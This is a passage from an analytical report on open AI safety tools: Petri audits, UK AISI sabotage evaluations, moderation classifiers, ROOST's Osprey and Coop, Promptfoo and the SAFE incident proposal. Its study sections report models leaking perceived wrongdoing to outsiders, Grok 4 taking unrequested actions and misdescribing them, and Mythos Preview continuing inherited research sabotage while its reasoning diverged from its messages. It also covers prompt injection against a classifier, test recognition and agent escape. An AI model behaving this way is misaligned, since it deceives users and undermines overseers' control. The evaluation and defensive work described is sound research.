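The individual transcripts were arguably more informative than the ranking. In one group of scenarios, the target model worked for a fictional organisation and found evidence of wrongdoing during a routine task such as summarising documents. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, though less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the organisation's leaders were not involved. But models sometimes also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they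 may have been following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. A benchmark with fixed questions would probably have missed this unless somebody had already thought to test for it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the comparison less dependent on one company. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each audited every target using 181 seeds, producing 362 transcripts per target. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an unrequested action and then misdescribing it.

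Anthropic advises Petri users to compare models and not to read much into the absolute scores, since those depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports outside tests of Petri 2.0 on small local models. At least one of Petri's 38 default scores reliably separated a safe model from a copy with its safety training removed, but others did not, in some cases because they measured traits that had little to do with safety. A team using Petri's default settings therefore still has to work out which scores matter for its purpose.

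### Petri and Anthropic's private version

Anthropic states that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A developer's own account of regular use is stronger evidence of adoption than any download count. However, Petri's role in the assessment can be quite small, as shown in one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents developers publish with models to describe their tests and risks.

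Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains two automated audits. The main one used a private suite with the same basic design as Petri. The other, in a separate section, used Petri 2.0 to compare Claude with other companies' models.

| | Private audit | Petri 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | About 1,150 | 181 |
| Sessions per model | About 2,300 | 362 |
| Tools available to the target | Simulated tools and real sandboxed computers | Simulated tools only |
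| Auditors | Claude models | One Claude model and one OpenAI model |
| Judges | Claude models | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Version of Mythos Preview | Final | A significantly earlier one |

The last row shows that the Petri comparison used an earlier version of the model, so its results could hardly have been the main reason to release the final one. Anthropic considered the earlier version generally weaker on the behaviours in question, so the comparison may understate how well the final model would have done.

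Anthropic says it keeps the larger suite private because published scenarios could end up in the training data of future models, which might then recognise the test. Some sessions would be hard to publish anyway, since they include copies of Anthropic's internal code or continue real sessions with its models. But this means outsiders cannot rerun the most important audit, which Anthropic's own models both conduct and grade. Anthropic did compare two Claude models in those roles and found no sign that Mythos Preview had favoured itself.

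The private suite is also growing faster than the public one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an audit with about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions per model, while Petri's built-in collection has stayed below 200. This fits the economists' prediction fairly well that a lab would share a common test runner and keep its best attacks private, although Anthropic's stated motive is to protect the test rather than to beat competitors.

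Outside contributors might help fill gaps in even the larger audit. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its investigations are in English, and that it has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. Good Petri seeds published in Hindi, for example, would help address the language gap. But published seeds carry the same risk that leads Anthropic to keep its own private, so they may be useful for only a limited time.

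### The UK institute builds on Petri

The UK AI Security Institute built tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a pre-release version of Petri, and the tool has since become a major part of how the institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an early round in which four models were given the role of research assistant inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage.

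A later round of testing covered early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release. The UK AI Security Institute built its framework on Petri but added its own agent code so that the models ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as they might at a real company. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios. Models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them. No model sabotaged the research unprompted.

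In a harder test, the institute then gave each model a record of work in which an earlier model had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning did not match its messages to the user. This test is a less direct measure of danger because a model may never inherit such a record in practice. The institute also warns that the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked.

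The institute adapted Petri instead of running the default package. It kept the parts it needed and replaced others, creating a test that Anthropic had not designed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports the same figures.

### What is known about other developers

There is much less evidence about other large developers. *Announcing Inspect Evals* mentions unnamed "frontier labs" among Inspect's early contributors. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, Allaire, reports broad adoption at Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok, presumably meaning Grok's developer, xAI. Allaire would know who sends him questions and code, but the notes are a second-hand summary on someone else's website and do not identify a team, a test or a model release. They make trials at those companies likely but are weak evidence of anything more.

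Evaluators can test a company's models with an open tool that the company has not adopted. Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi all appear in Petri's first results because Anthropic ran the tool on them through public APIs. CAISI tested DeepSeek's model with Inspect, which did not require DeepSeek to install the tool. The UK institute has partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and runs many of its evaluations of leading models on Inspect, so all three companies probably receive some Inspect results.

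Anthropic dominates the documented cases partly because it publishes so much. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's system card for that model sparse compared with the enormous ones Anthropic releases. A shorter card has less room to name tools, so comparing how often companies mention open software would partly measure how much they write.

### Does a release ever depend on an open tool?

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published frameworks that tie deployment to risk thresholds. Such a framework could name an open test, a version and a score that would stop a launch. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviews evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and observes that the companies define and measure their thresholds quite differently. It also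 cites a finding that no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Outsiders who cannot fully reconstruct a test will struggle to trace its influence on a decision.

Anthropic uses automated audits as part of its public case for its models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its announcement cited an automated assessment that had found a low level of misaligned behaviour. However, the assessment apparently used the private suite, and citing a favourable result does not show that Anthropic would delay a launch over a bad one.

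The best evidence that open tools affect releases is indirect. Anthropic says in its September card that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions. The UK institute has been one of those evaluators, and the institute's sabotage tests build on Petri. Anthropic therefore probably had a result from an open tool available when it decided on a launch, though how much the result affected the decision is unclear. In response to the outside tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was disappointed by how readily the model continued the sabotage, but believed this to be "a fairly narrow weakness" in a model that had otherwise improved.

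## How platforms and businesses adopt open safety filters and scanners

A chat platform has to check millions of messages a day, each before the recipient reads it, while an AI developer can spend days testing a model before release. A tool that suits a research institute may therefore be too slow or too expensive for a platform.

Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, suggest asking four questions about a filter: how accurate it is on the platform's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it is, and how easily staff can adjust it when the policy changes. They cite a 1996 case in which a profanity filter kept residents of Scunthorpe, England, from signing up for AOL because it matched four letters in the town's name.

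Platforms have two more needs that matter less to researchers. A filter has to work with the platform's existing systems, including the screens its moderators use, and someone has to be available to fix it when it fails, even on nights and weekends.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is easy to adjust because the operator can change its rules by editing a document. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, explains how.

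An online marketplace that wants to stop spam would first write a policy with four parts: instructions to the model, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and a few short borderline examples. The guide's sample policy counts an unrequested advert for a course as spam, but not a welcome guide sent to a new subscriber. OpenAI recommends avoiding vague words such as "usually", stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens.

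The marketplace's software then sends the policy as the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the suspect post as the user's message. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The label can be a 0 or 1, a category code, or a short record that cites the relevant rules and gives a rationale. OpenAI recommends the single digit when speed matters most and the rationale when accuracy matters most. The marketplace, not the model, decides whether a violation leads to deletion, a warning or review by a moderator.

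Writing the policy may be the hardest step. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies through ROOST in March 2026, covering six risks to teenagers, such as dangerous challenges and violent role-play. OpenAI calls these policies a starting point, and they omit parts of its internal policies.

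### How accurate the model is

OpenAI tested both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard against Safety Reasoner, the private system they derive from, and against general models. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

| Model | Several policies at once, all labels right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
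|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (private) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how well the model applies each policy, because the model receives several policies together and an item counts as correct only if every label is right. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the model flags.

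The smaller model does nearly as well as the larger one, so many platforms would have little reason to pay for the larger. The larger model needs a top-end NVIDIA H100 processor, while OpenAI recommends the smaller one for quick responses. According to the user guide, putting more than one policy in a prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A platform can avoid this loss by checking each post against one policy at a time, but it then pays for several runs per post.

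OpenAI ran these tests itself and mostly used its own policies, so a platform with different rules has to measure accuracy on its own content. OpenAI suggests training a traditional classifier for more complex risks, but gives no figures for how far a well-trained one can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A marketplace with years of labelled spam should probably train a classifier. The reasoning model is a better fit for a scam that appeared last week, or for a subtle category in which the platform has few examples and can wait for an answer.

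OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the policy the model is supposed to apply. A moderator handling an appeal would have to check that a cited rule exists and fits the post.

People may also be able to manipulate the model's verdict. One of OpenAI's tests checked whether a user's message could make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in the system message. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the general models they derive from. The test used chat, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for these models, and rates in moderation could be quite different. But moderation also puts the policy in the system message and the suspect post in the user's message, so a spammer could try adding instructions to a post.

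### Llama Guard and NVIDIA's filters

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which has a licence dated April 2025, has a built-in policy. It labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names which of 14 categories it violates, such as violent crimes, privacy, self-harm or elections. A company that is satisfied with those categories doesn't need to write its own policy. Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, while gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text.

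On Meta's own English test, the model caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. If a chatbot sends a million replies a day and 10,000 of them are unsafe, a filter with the English rates would flag 6,900 unsafe replies and 108,900 safe ones, so 94% of its flags would be mistakes. Blocking every flagged reply would annoy many users, and sending them all to moderators would require a very large team. It is therefore often worth running a second, more careful check on the flagged replies.

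These scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's because the test sets and policies differ. Meta leaves out comparisons with rival models for the same reason. Meta's licence requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask for permission to use the model, which Meta can refuse. Some of the largest platforms therefore cannot use Llama Guard as freely as software under Apache 2.0.

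NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* is a small classifier fine-tuned from one of Google's open models. It can check a prompt, an image and a reply together. The version NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 June also accepts a developer's own policy, so developers no longer need one model for a fixed list and another for custom rules.

NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, software that places safety checks around a chatbot. In tests reported in NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, the first check raised detection of policy violations from 75% to 83% and added about half a second of delay. Further checks brought detection close to 99% with little extra delay, though the system handled fewer requests overall.

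A half-second delay is tolerable in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, but much less so in the chat window of a fast game. Ponak and colleagues explain in their guide that live chat has long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write out their answers take seconds per check. Musubi, a company that sells moderation services, released PolicyLM in October 2026 to avoid that delay. The model reads the platform's policy but returns only a score between 0 and 1 for each category, in one pass. Musubi and ROOST wrote the guide together to mark PolicyLM's launch, so a platform should time the model on its own traffic before relying on it.

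### How ROOST obtained Osprey and Coop

ROOST has worked mainly on software that acts on a filter's labels since it launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) lists four ways it gets tools: opening up existing products, accepting donated code, reviving abandoned projects and writing new software.

Discord's engineers spent months separating Osprey from the company's internal systems so that Discord could donate the software, according to Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*. ROOST announced the project in July 2025, published a first version that October and presented version 1.0 at the start of February 2026.

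Cove, the startup whose technology became Coop, ran its software as a managed service for customers such as the document company Notion. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes buying the technology with philanthropic donations as the easy part, because nobody outside Cove could run the software. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that platforms could install it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026.

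On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to a registry that governments and UN agencies use to find open technology. The alliance, which uses "public good" more loosely than economists do, reviews matters such as licensing, ownership, documentation and privacy. Its certificate is useful to a cautious buyer but does not measure how much abuse Coop catches.

OpenAI and ROOST suggest connecting Osprey to gpt-oss-safeguard. Osprey's ordinary rules would handle clear cases, such as a banned keyword, and call the model only for ambiguous ones, such as satire or coded language. Osprey would log which rule called the model and what the model returned. The link between ROOST's own tools, Osprey and Coop, is less advanced. When ROOST released Coop 1.0, the two still ran separately, and moderators using Coop could not see what Osprey had flagged.

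### Bluesky and Osprey

The social network Bluesky grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to 39 million in September 2025. Its previous rules engine, AutoMod, had no visual interface, and every rule was written into its code. Chang explains in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that an analyst who spotted a new scam had to ask an engineer to write the rule. For investigations, Bluesky relied on outside vendors' products, which could search only the fields the vendors had chosen.

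With Osprey, analysts write the rules themselves. One rule of about 20 lines targets T-shirt spam by labeling an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. To install Osprey, engineers connected it to Bluesky's stream of events, wrote functions for Bluesky's own moderation actions and built a receiver that carries out Osprey's decisions in the existing moderation console.

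Osprey now processes over 45 million events a day at Bluesky, with peaks above 5,900 a second. Its rules trigger more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, or about one for every 450 events. The safety team creates 22 rules a month, up from 13. Chang also reports early estimates that the team's data storage costs fell by about 70%, saving over $70,000 a year. Those figures imply that storage previously cost around $100,000 a year.

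These figures are good evidence that Bluesky depends on Osprey, which Bluesky's head of trust and safety, Aaron Rodericks, has called a "cornerstone" of the operation. The figures are weaker evidence that users are better off. ROOST published the case study, which doesn't report how many of the 100,000 daily actions were mistakes. The extra rules may partly reflect extra spam on a network that had more than doubled in size.

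Discord runs Osprey on "orders of magnitude" more events than Bluesky does, according to a ROOST conference talk. Discord says it applies thousands of rules to hundreds of types of action. The Matrix.org Foundation, which supports an open messaging network, uses Osprey and contributes to it.

### Kyodo and Coop

Kyodo, a two-year-old messaging platform, is a better test of whether these tools help small companies. Its in-house review system had no queues and could group reports only by user, and its backlog kept growing. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo moved to Coop within two weeks of trying it.

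Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop on rented servers. According to ROOST, that is 60% less than the alternatives. The $260 covers infrastructure but not the time of the six people who review cases or the engineers who maintain the system. In one week, the reviewers handled roughly 5,600 cases, or more than 900 each.

The child-safety results matter most. Kyodo had been filing its reports of child sexual abuse material by hand with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Using Coop's built-in connection to NCMEC, it filed 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST says these threats would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be true, but Kyodo was already finding some cases before the switch, and ROOST gives no earlier count for comparison.

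ROOST also presents Coop as a way for Kyodo to keep all of its safety data within its own systems. But ROOST's diagram of the installation shows that Coop checks content with OpenAI's moderation service, which runs on OpenAI's computers. A platform that hosts its own review software can still depend on a closed service for detection.

OpenAI strengthened this link on 16 November 2026, when it launched a classifier that detects previously unseen abuse images and connects to Coop. The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply and show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. As ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out, Coop is the only free tool that does both, so a small platform may adopt it partly to qualify for OpenAI's closed classifier. OpenAI's documentation states that the classifier performs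 worse on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and that nobody has yet tested it on video.

Other users of Coop have published less. Notion kept using it after ROOST took it over. One organisation that serves tens of millions of people told ROOST that self-hosting Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. ROOST does not name the organisation or give the amounts, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

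### Paying someone to run the free software

Kyodo's installation went badly at first because Coop's documentation was incomplete. ROOST's community helped Kyodo's engineers interpret error logs and reduce wasted storage, and one fault was fixed within two days of Kyodo reporting it. Volunteers and a nonprofit can give this much help to an early adopter with six reviewers, but they may not be able to do so for hundreds of platforms at once. Large companies also usually want a contract that guarantees support.

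Musubi runs Coop for customers as a paid hosted service. Discord compares this to Red Hat, which built a large business on services for the free Linux operating system. Musubi can't limit the code to paying customers, but it can limit hosting to them, which gives it a commercial reason to keep Coop working. Customers no longer need engineers to look after the servers, but they presumably have to trust Musubi with very sensitive data. Cove also sold moderation as a managed service, so Coop has returned to that model, but unhappy customers can now take the software elsewhere.

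### Scanners that businesses run before release

Businesses can use garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo in the weeks before a product launches and again for each later update. A bank preparing a customer-service chatbot might run garak overnight to look for known weaknesses, then have its security staff use PyRIT for longer attacks that adapt to the chatbot's replies. The bank's developers could run Promptfoo in their build pipeline, the series of automatic checks that new code goes through before it reaches customers.

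Promptfoo also tests the whole application, including its instructions and its access to data. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes agents that talk to a company's chatbot as an attacker would, analyse why an attack worked and refine it. The agents look for failures such as a chatbot promising something the company cannot deliver, a chatbot revealing a database's contents to a customer, or a homework tutor expressing political opinions. A bank could have the first two problems even with a very safe model.

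Anyone can install garak or PyRIT without telling NVIDIA or Microsoft, so it is hard to know how many businesses use them. Promptfoo, a startup trying to attract investors and customers, published several counts of its users before OpenAI agreed to buy it. These counts seem to conflict unless they are read in chronological order.

| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, press release | Over 100,000 | More than 30 |
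| July 2025, founders' post | Over 125,000 | "More than 30" and "40+" |
| Undated, after July 2025 | Over 200,000 | Over 80 |
| March 2026 | Over 350,000 in total, 130,000 active each month | More than 25%, or at least 125 |

The first row comes from Promptfoo (2025) and the third from Insight Partners, which invested in the company. The figure of 125,000 comes from *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, where the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in one place that this many developers "use" the software and in another that they "have downloaded" it. The higher figure, which counts everyone who has ever used the software, comes from the founders' *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, published eight months later. Some of the confusion arose because The Next Web presented the old figure as current in the introduction to its March 2026 article, although the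 same article dates it to the 2025 funding round.

The best measure of regular use is the 130,000 developers active each month as of March 2026, about 37% of the total. OpenAI (2026) repeated the Fortune 500 share when it announced the purchase, but as the buyer it was not an independent source. A company with 100,000 employees can be included in that share because one team tests one chatbot. The founders' July 2025 claim that companies run Promptfoo in their build pipelines is more informative, since a failed check there can stop a release if the company has set up its pipeline that way.

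### Donors, users and sponsors

Companies appear on an open-source project's website for different reasons, and only some of them run the software.

| Organisation | What it has done |
|---|---|
| Discord | Donated Osprey and runs the reworked version in production |
| Bluesky | Runs Osprey in production |
| Kyodo | Runs Coop in production |
| OpenAI | Released gpt-oss-safeguard but has described using its private Safety Reasoner in its own products |
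| Roblox | Published safety models for others to use |
| Microsoft | Appears among ROOST's partners but not among Osprey's listed users |

Discord has the strongest commitment of the donors because it depends on the software it gave away. It says it runs the same version in production that anyone can install, so a fault in the public code affects Discord too. The executive who wrote this also chairs ROOST's board. OpenAI, by contrast, could keep improving Safety Reasoner, which beat the open models by about six points or more on the multi-policy test, without updating the open models. OpenAI names Discord and three other organisations as early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is evidence only that they tried it.

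Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reports that ROOST's partners agreed at its launch to use its tools and contribute code. Bluesky was still planning to adopt Osprey in July 2025 and was running it by February 2026. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists 26 partners, including Google, Microsoft and Zoom, but names only Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Some of the others may use ROOST's tools privately, and ROOST acknowledges that organisations it has never met are running Coop.

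Activity on Coop's code page reveals little about who uses the tool. By mid-September 2026, ROOST (2026) had recorded 20,107 copies of the code made by 2,057 distinct copiers, but only 942 distinct visitors to the page. Automated systems probably made many of those copies.

Discord claims that open safety tools now cover more than 360 million users across several platforms. It gives no breakdown, and a person with accounts on two platforms may be counted twice. Discord's own users presumably make up a large part of the total, and Osprey already protected them before it became open source. They benefit from the open release only through what other contributors have added since. Bluesky's analysts and Kyodo's six reviewers, however, gained tools they did not have before.

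## Who owns and steers the projects

Discord runs its moderation on Osprey, software that it has given away, so it now depends partly on other people's decisions about how Osprey develops. Companies that use Inspect, Petri or Promptfoo are in a similar position. Control of such a project consists of at least six powers, which one organisation may hold or several may share.

| Power | What its holder can do | What someone who forks the project gets |
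|---|---|---|
| Merging code | Accept or refuse each proposed change | Full power over the copy |
| Publishing releases | Decide what users receive when they install or update | A new package under another name |
| Setting the roadmap | Choose which features and repairs come first | A free choice, if anyone is available to do the work |
| Owning the name | Decide who may use the trademark and website | Nothing |
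| Choosing the licence | Set the terms for future versions | The old terms, for the code already copied |
| Hiring maintainers | Decide who can afford to spend the working week on the project | Nobody, unless the fork can pay or persuade them |

Publishing releases affects users most immediately. A laboratory that runs `pip install inspect-ai` receives whatever the holder of that package name last published. Hiring takes longer to have an effect but can matter more than the rest. If a company moves a maintainer to another product, that person may keep the authority to merge changes but no longer have time to review them.

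### What an open licence guarantees

The MIT and Apache licences protect a user's rights to the copy they already have. A bank that downloaded Promptfoo last year may keep running, changing and sharing that version, whatever the project's new owner does. But neither licence obliges anyone to release another version, fix a fault or answer a question. A company can also release its next version under stricter terms, as several open-source companies have done. Both licences allow use in closed products, so the company can usually include outsiders' contributions in that version if it keeps the required notices.

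If OpenAI stopped supporting rival companies' models in Promptfoo, the bank could fork the last version that supported them the same day, at no charge. But the people who know the code best would still work for OpenAI, and the usual installation command would still fetch OpenAI's version. The fork would need a new name, new maintainers and a way to tell 130,000 monthly users that it existed. Every other bank would benefit from the fork too, so each might wait for another to start it.

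Maintainers still have a reason to keep users content, because unhappy users can fork the project. The threat is most credible when outsiders already know the code well. METR, for example, runs its own lightly patched forks of Inspect, so it would have a head start on developing a separate version if it ever had a serious disagreement with the maintainers.

### Tools that one company runs

NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT are the simplest cases, because each company alone can decide how many engineers to assign to its tool, which attacks to add next and when to stop work on it. If the company rejects outsiders' changes, they can only fork the project.

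Both companies also release AI models, so each maintains a tool that can find faults in its own products and its competitors'. Open code offers some protection against bias, because anyone can read a probe and see whether it treats one company's models unfairly. It is much harder to notice that a probe was never written because its results would have embarrassed the owner. Neglect is probably the more common risk, since a company may lose interest in a free tool when its business changes.

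### A government institute and a nonprofit

Inspect differs because its main owner, the UK AI Security Institute, does not sell models. The institute needs the framework for its own work, so upkeep is part of its testing costs. Apollo Research has had features arrive by the next morning, which shows that a government project can move quickly.

Government ownership also has weaknesses. A later government could cut the institute's budget or change its mission, and a security institute's priorities may not suit a company that wants to test a customer-service chatbot. Developing Inspect jointly with Meridian Labs somewhat reduces the first risk because Meridian also employs people who understand the code, although it would still have to find the money to pay them.

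### Anthropic hands over Petri

Petri began with a conflict of interest because Anthropic designed the test and its own model ranked first. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs. It said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

The transfer coincided with the release of Petri 3.0, which separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each separately. The new version also connects to Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, which tests one chosen behaviour in much more depth. An add-on called Dish makes the test more realistic by using a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Realism matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

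Meridian Labs now decides which scenarios Petri includes and how it scores them. It does not control Anthropic's larger private suite, which remains the main audit in the company's system cards. Meridian may need developers' help to use Dish on closed products, because the developers control the prompts and software that Dish is supposed to reproduce.

The handover put Meridian Labs in charge of Petri but did not settle who funds it. Anyone judging the tool's independence would want to know how much of Meridian Labs' money comes from companies whose models Petri tests. The nonprofit now also works on Inspect and Scout, so if it ran short of money, evaluators could lose support for all three tools at once.

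### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

OpenAI, which makes AI models, acquired Promptfoo, a startup with 23 employees that tested models from across the industry. OpenAI did not disclose the price. According to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), the data firm PitchBook had valued the startup at $119 million the year before.

When the two sides announced the deal in March 2026, OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to maintain the open-source tools for "any AI model or application" and to support a diverse range of providers. The Next Web said the commitment to the current licence was the one to watch, and counted more than 248 contributors to the project.

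OpenAI has so far kept Promptfoo under the MIT licence. Promptfoo's code page showed 8,187 commits, or recorded changes, in April, and a user's copy contained 8,699 by August. The person who made the copy may have added some of the 512 extra commits, but the total suggests that work continued after the purchase. The count doesn't show whose needs the work served, since a commit may correct a typing error or add a family of attacks.

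OpenAI could, without breaking the licence, add the best new attacks to Frontier but not to the free version of Promptfoo, or be slow to support a competitor's new model. A bank that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic should watch how soon the tool supports each company's new models and whether Frontier's features also reach the public code.

Promptfoo might not have stayed neutral even if OpenAI had not bought it, because its investors would have wanted a return at some point, perhaps through higher prices or a smaller free version. OpenAI can also afford to pay the team for years without any income from the open-source tool. But Promptfoo has no independent board or foundation to hold OpenAI to its promises if OpenAI's plans change.

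### ROOST and its largest user

ROOST is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could profit by selling Osprey or Coop to a competitor of the platforms that use them. Its technical committee gives engineers a formal role in its projects, though they don't own them.

Discord still has considerable influence because it is Osprey's largest known user and employs ROOST's board chair. This helps the project, since Discord's engineers know the software well. But a small platform such as Kyodo has different needs, including simple installation and low server costs. If ROOST's donors lost interest and Discord became its main funder, those needs could easily become a lower priority.

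### NVIDIA starts an alliance

NVIDIA started the largest recent attempt to organise this work, the Open Secure AI Alliance. It launched on 27 July 2026 with more than 35 partners to develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Dell and HPE among the partners, and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent.

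In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues that defenders can secure AI agents better with tools they can inspect and run themselves. An agent consists of a model, a harness (the software that lets the model take actions) and guardrails that limit it, so defenders have to secure identities, permissions and logs as well as the model. NVIDIA cites a recent security incident in which closed AI tools hindered the defenders' investigation.

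NVIDIA contributed models, data and NOOA, a new framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Other contributions included Microsoft's MDASH, in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs and debate whether each one is real, and work by IBM and Red Hat on digitally signed patches. However, the alliance did not necessarily gain control of what its members listed. Hugging Face's Safetensors, a safe file format for model weights, went to a separate body, the PyTorch Foundation.

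NVIDIA also used the launch to urge policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and to warn against blanket restrictions on the most capable ones. It has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run them on their own computers need chips. This political appeal may help explain why some leading developers stayed out. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had not joined because he was concerned about open-weight models being used as weapons. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all AI models.

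Other critics objected to the alliance's structure. In its launch statement, NVIDIA named the partners and invited others to join, but included no charter and did not explain who votes or how members settle disputes. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, argued that the project needed "one neutral home". In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, his colleague Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed an industry consortium.

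### Sharing reports of what went wrong

The alliance had grown to more than 120 members by 4 August, eight days after its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). It also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan for companies to learn from each other's failures. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft and then opened it to public comment, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*.

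Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also have to meet deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers (Cybersecurity Dive).

If an agent escaped from a test and reached a real company's server, its developer would preserve the prompts, the agent's actions, the software versions, the access credentials and a timeline. SAFE would collect and analyse the case in confidence, and the people affected would quickly receive a warning. Reviewers would examine the whole system, and check whether a cloud provider or testing company had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

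If similar failures kept occurring, SAFE would turn the lessons into tests, detection rules and recommended settings that others could use. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft's suggestions for this kind of incident include blocking network access by default, limiting the agent to approved targets, having someone independent check the isolation, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. Inspect's standard sandbox already blocks network access by default.

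The published tests and rules would be a public good, but companies would have reason to withhold the reports behind them. A company that reports a failure risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from the report without taking that risk. SAFE's promise of confidentiality reduces the risk, but it also makes the choice of host important, because the host would hold sensitive information about competing companies. Unhappy members could leave with copies of SAFE's published tests but not its confidential records.

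Without three leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, SAFE would also receive fewer reports about the most capable closed models, although those companies' customers could still report what they had seen. Under the draft, SAFE's members would include model developers, customers, independent researchers, infrastructure operators and governments. By October, NVIDIA had added Amazon to its partner list, but none of the three missing developers.

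### The alliance moves to the Linux Foundation

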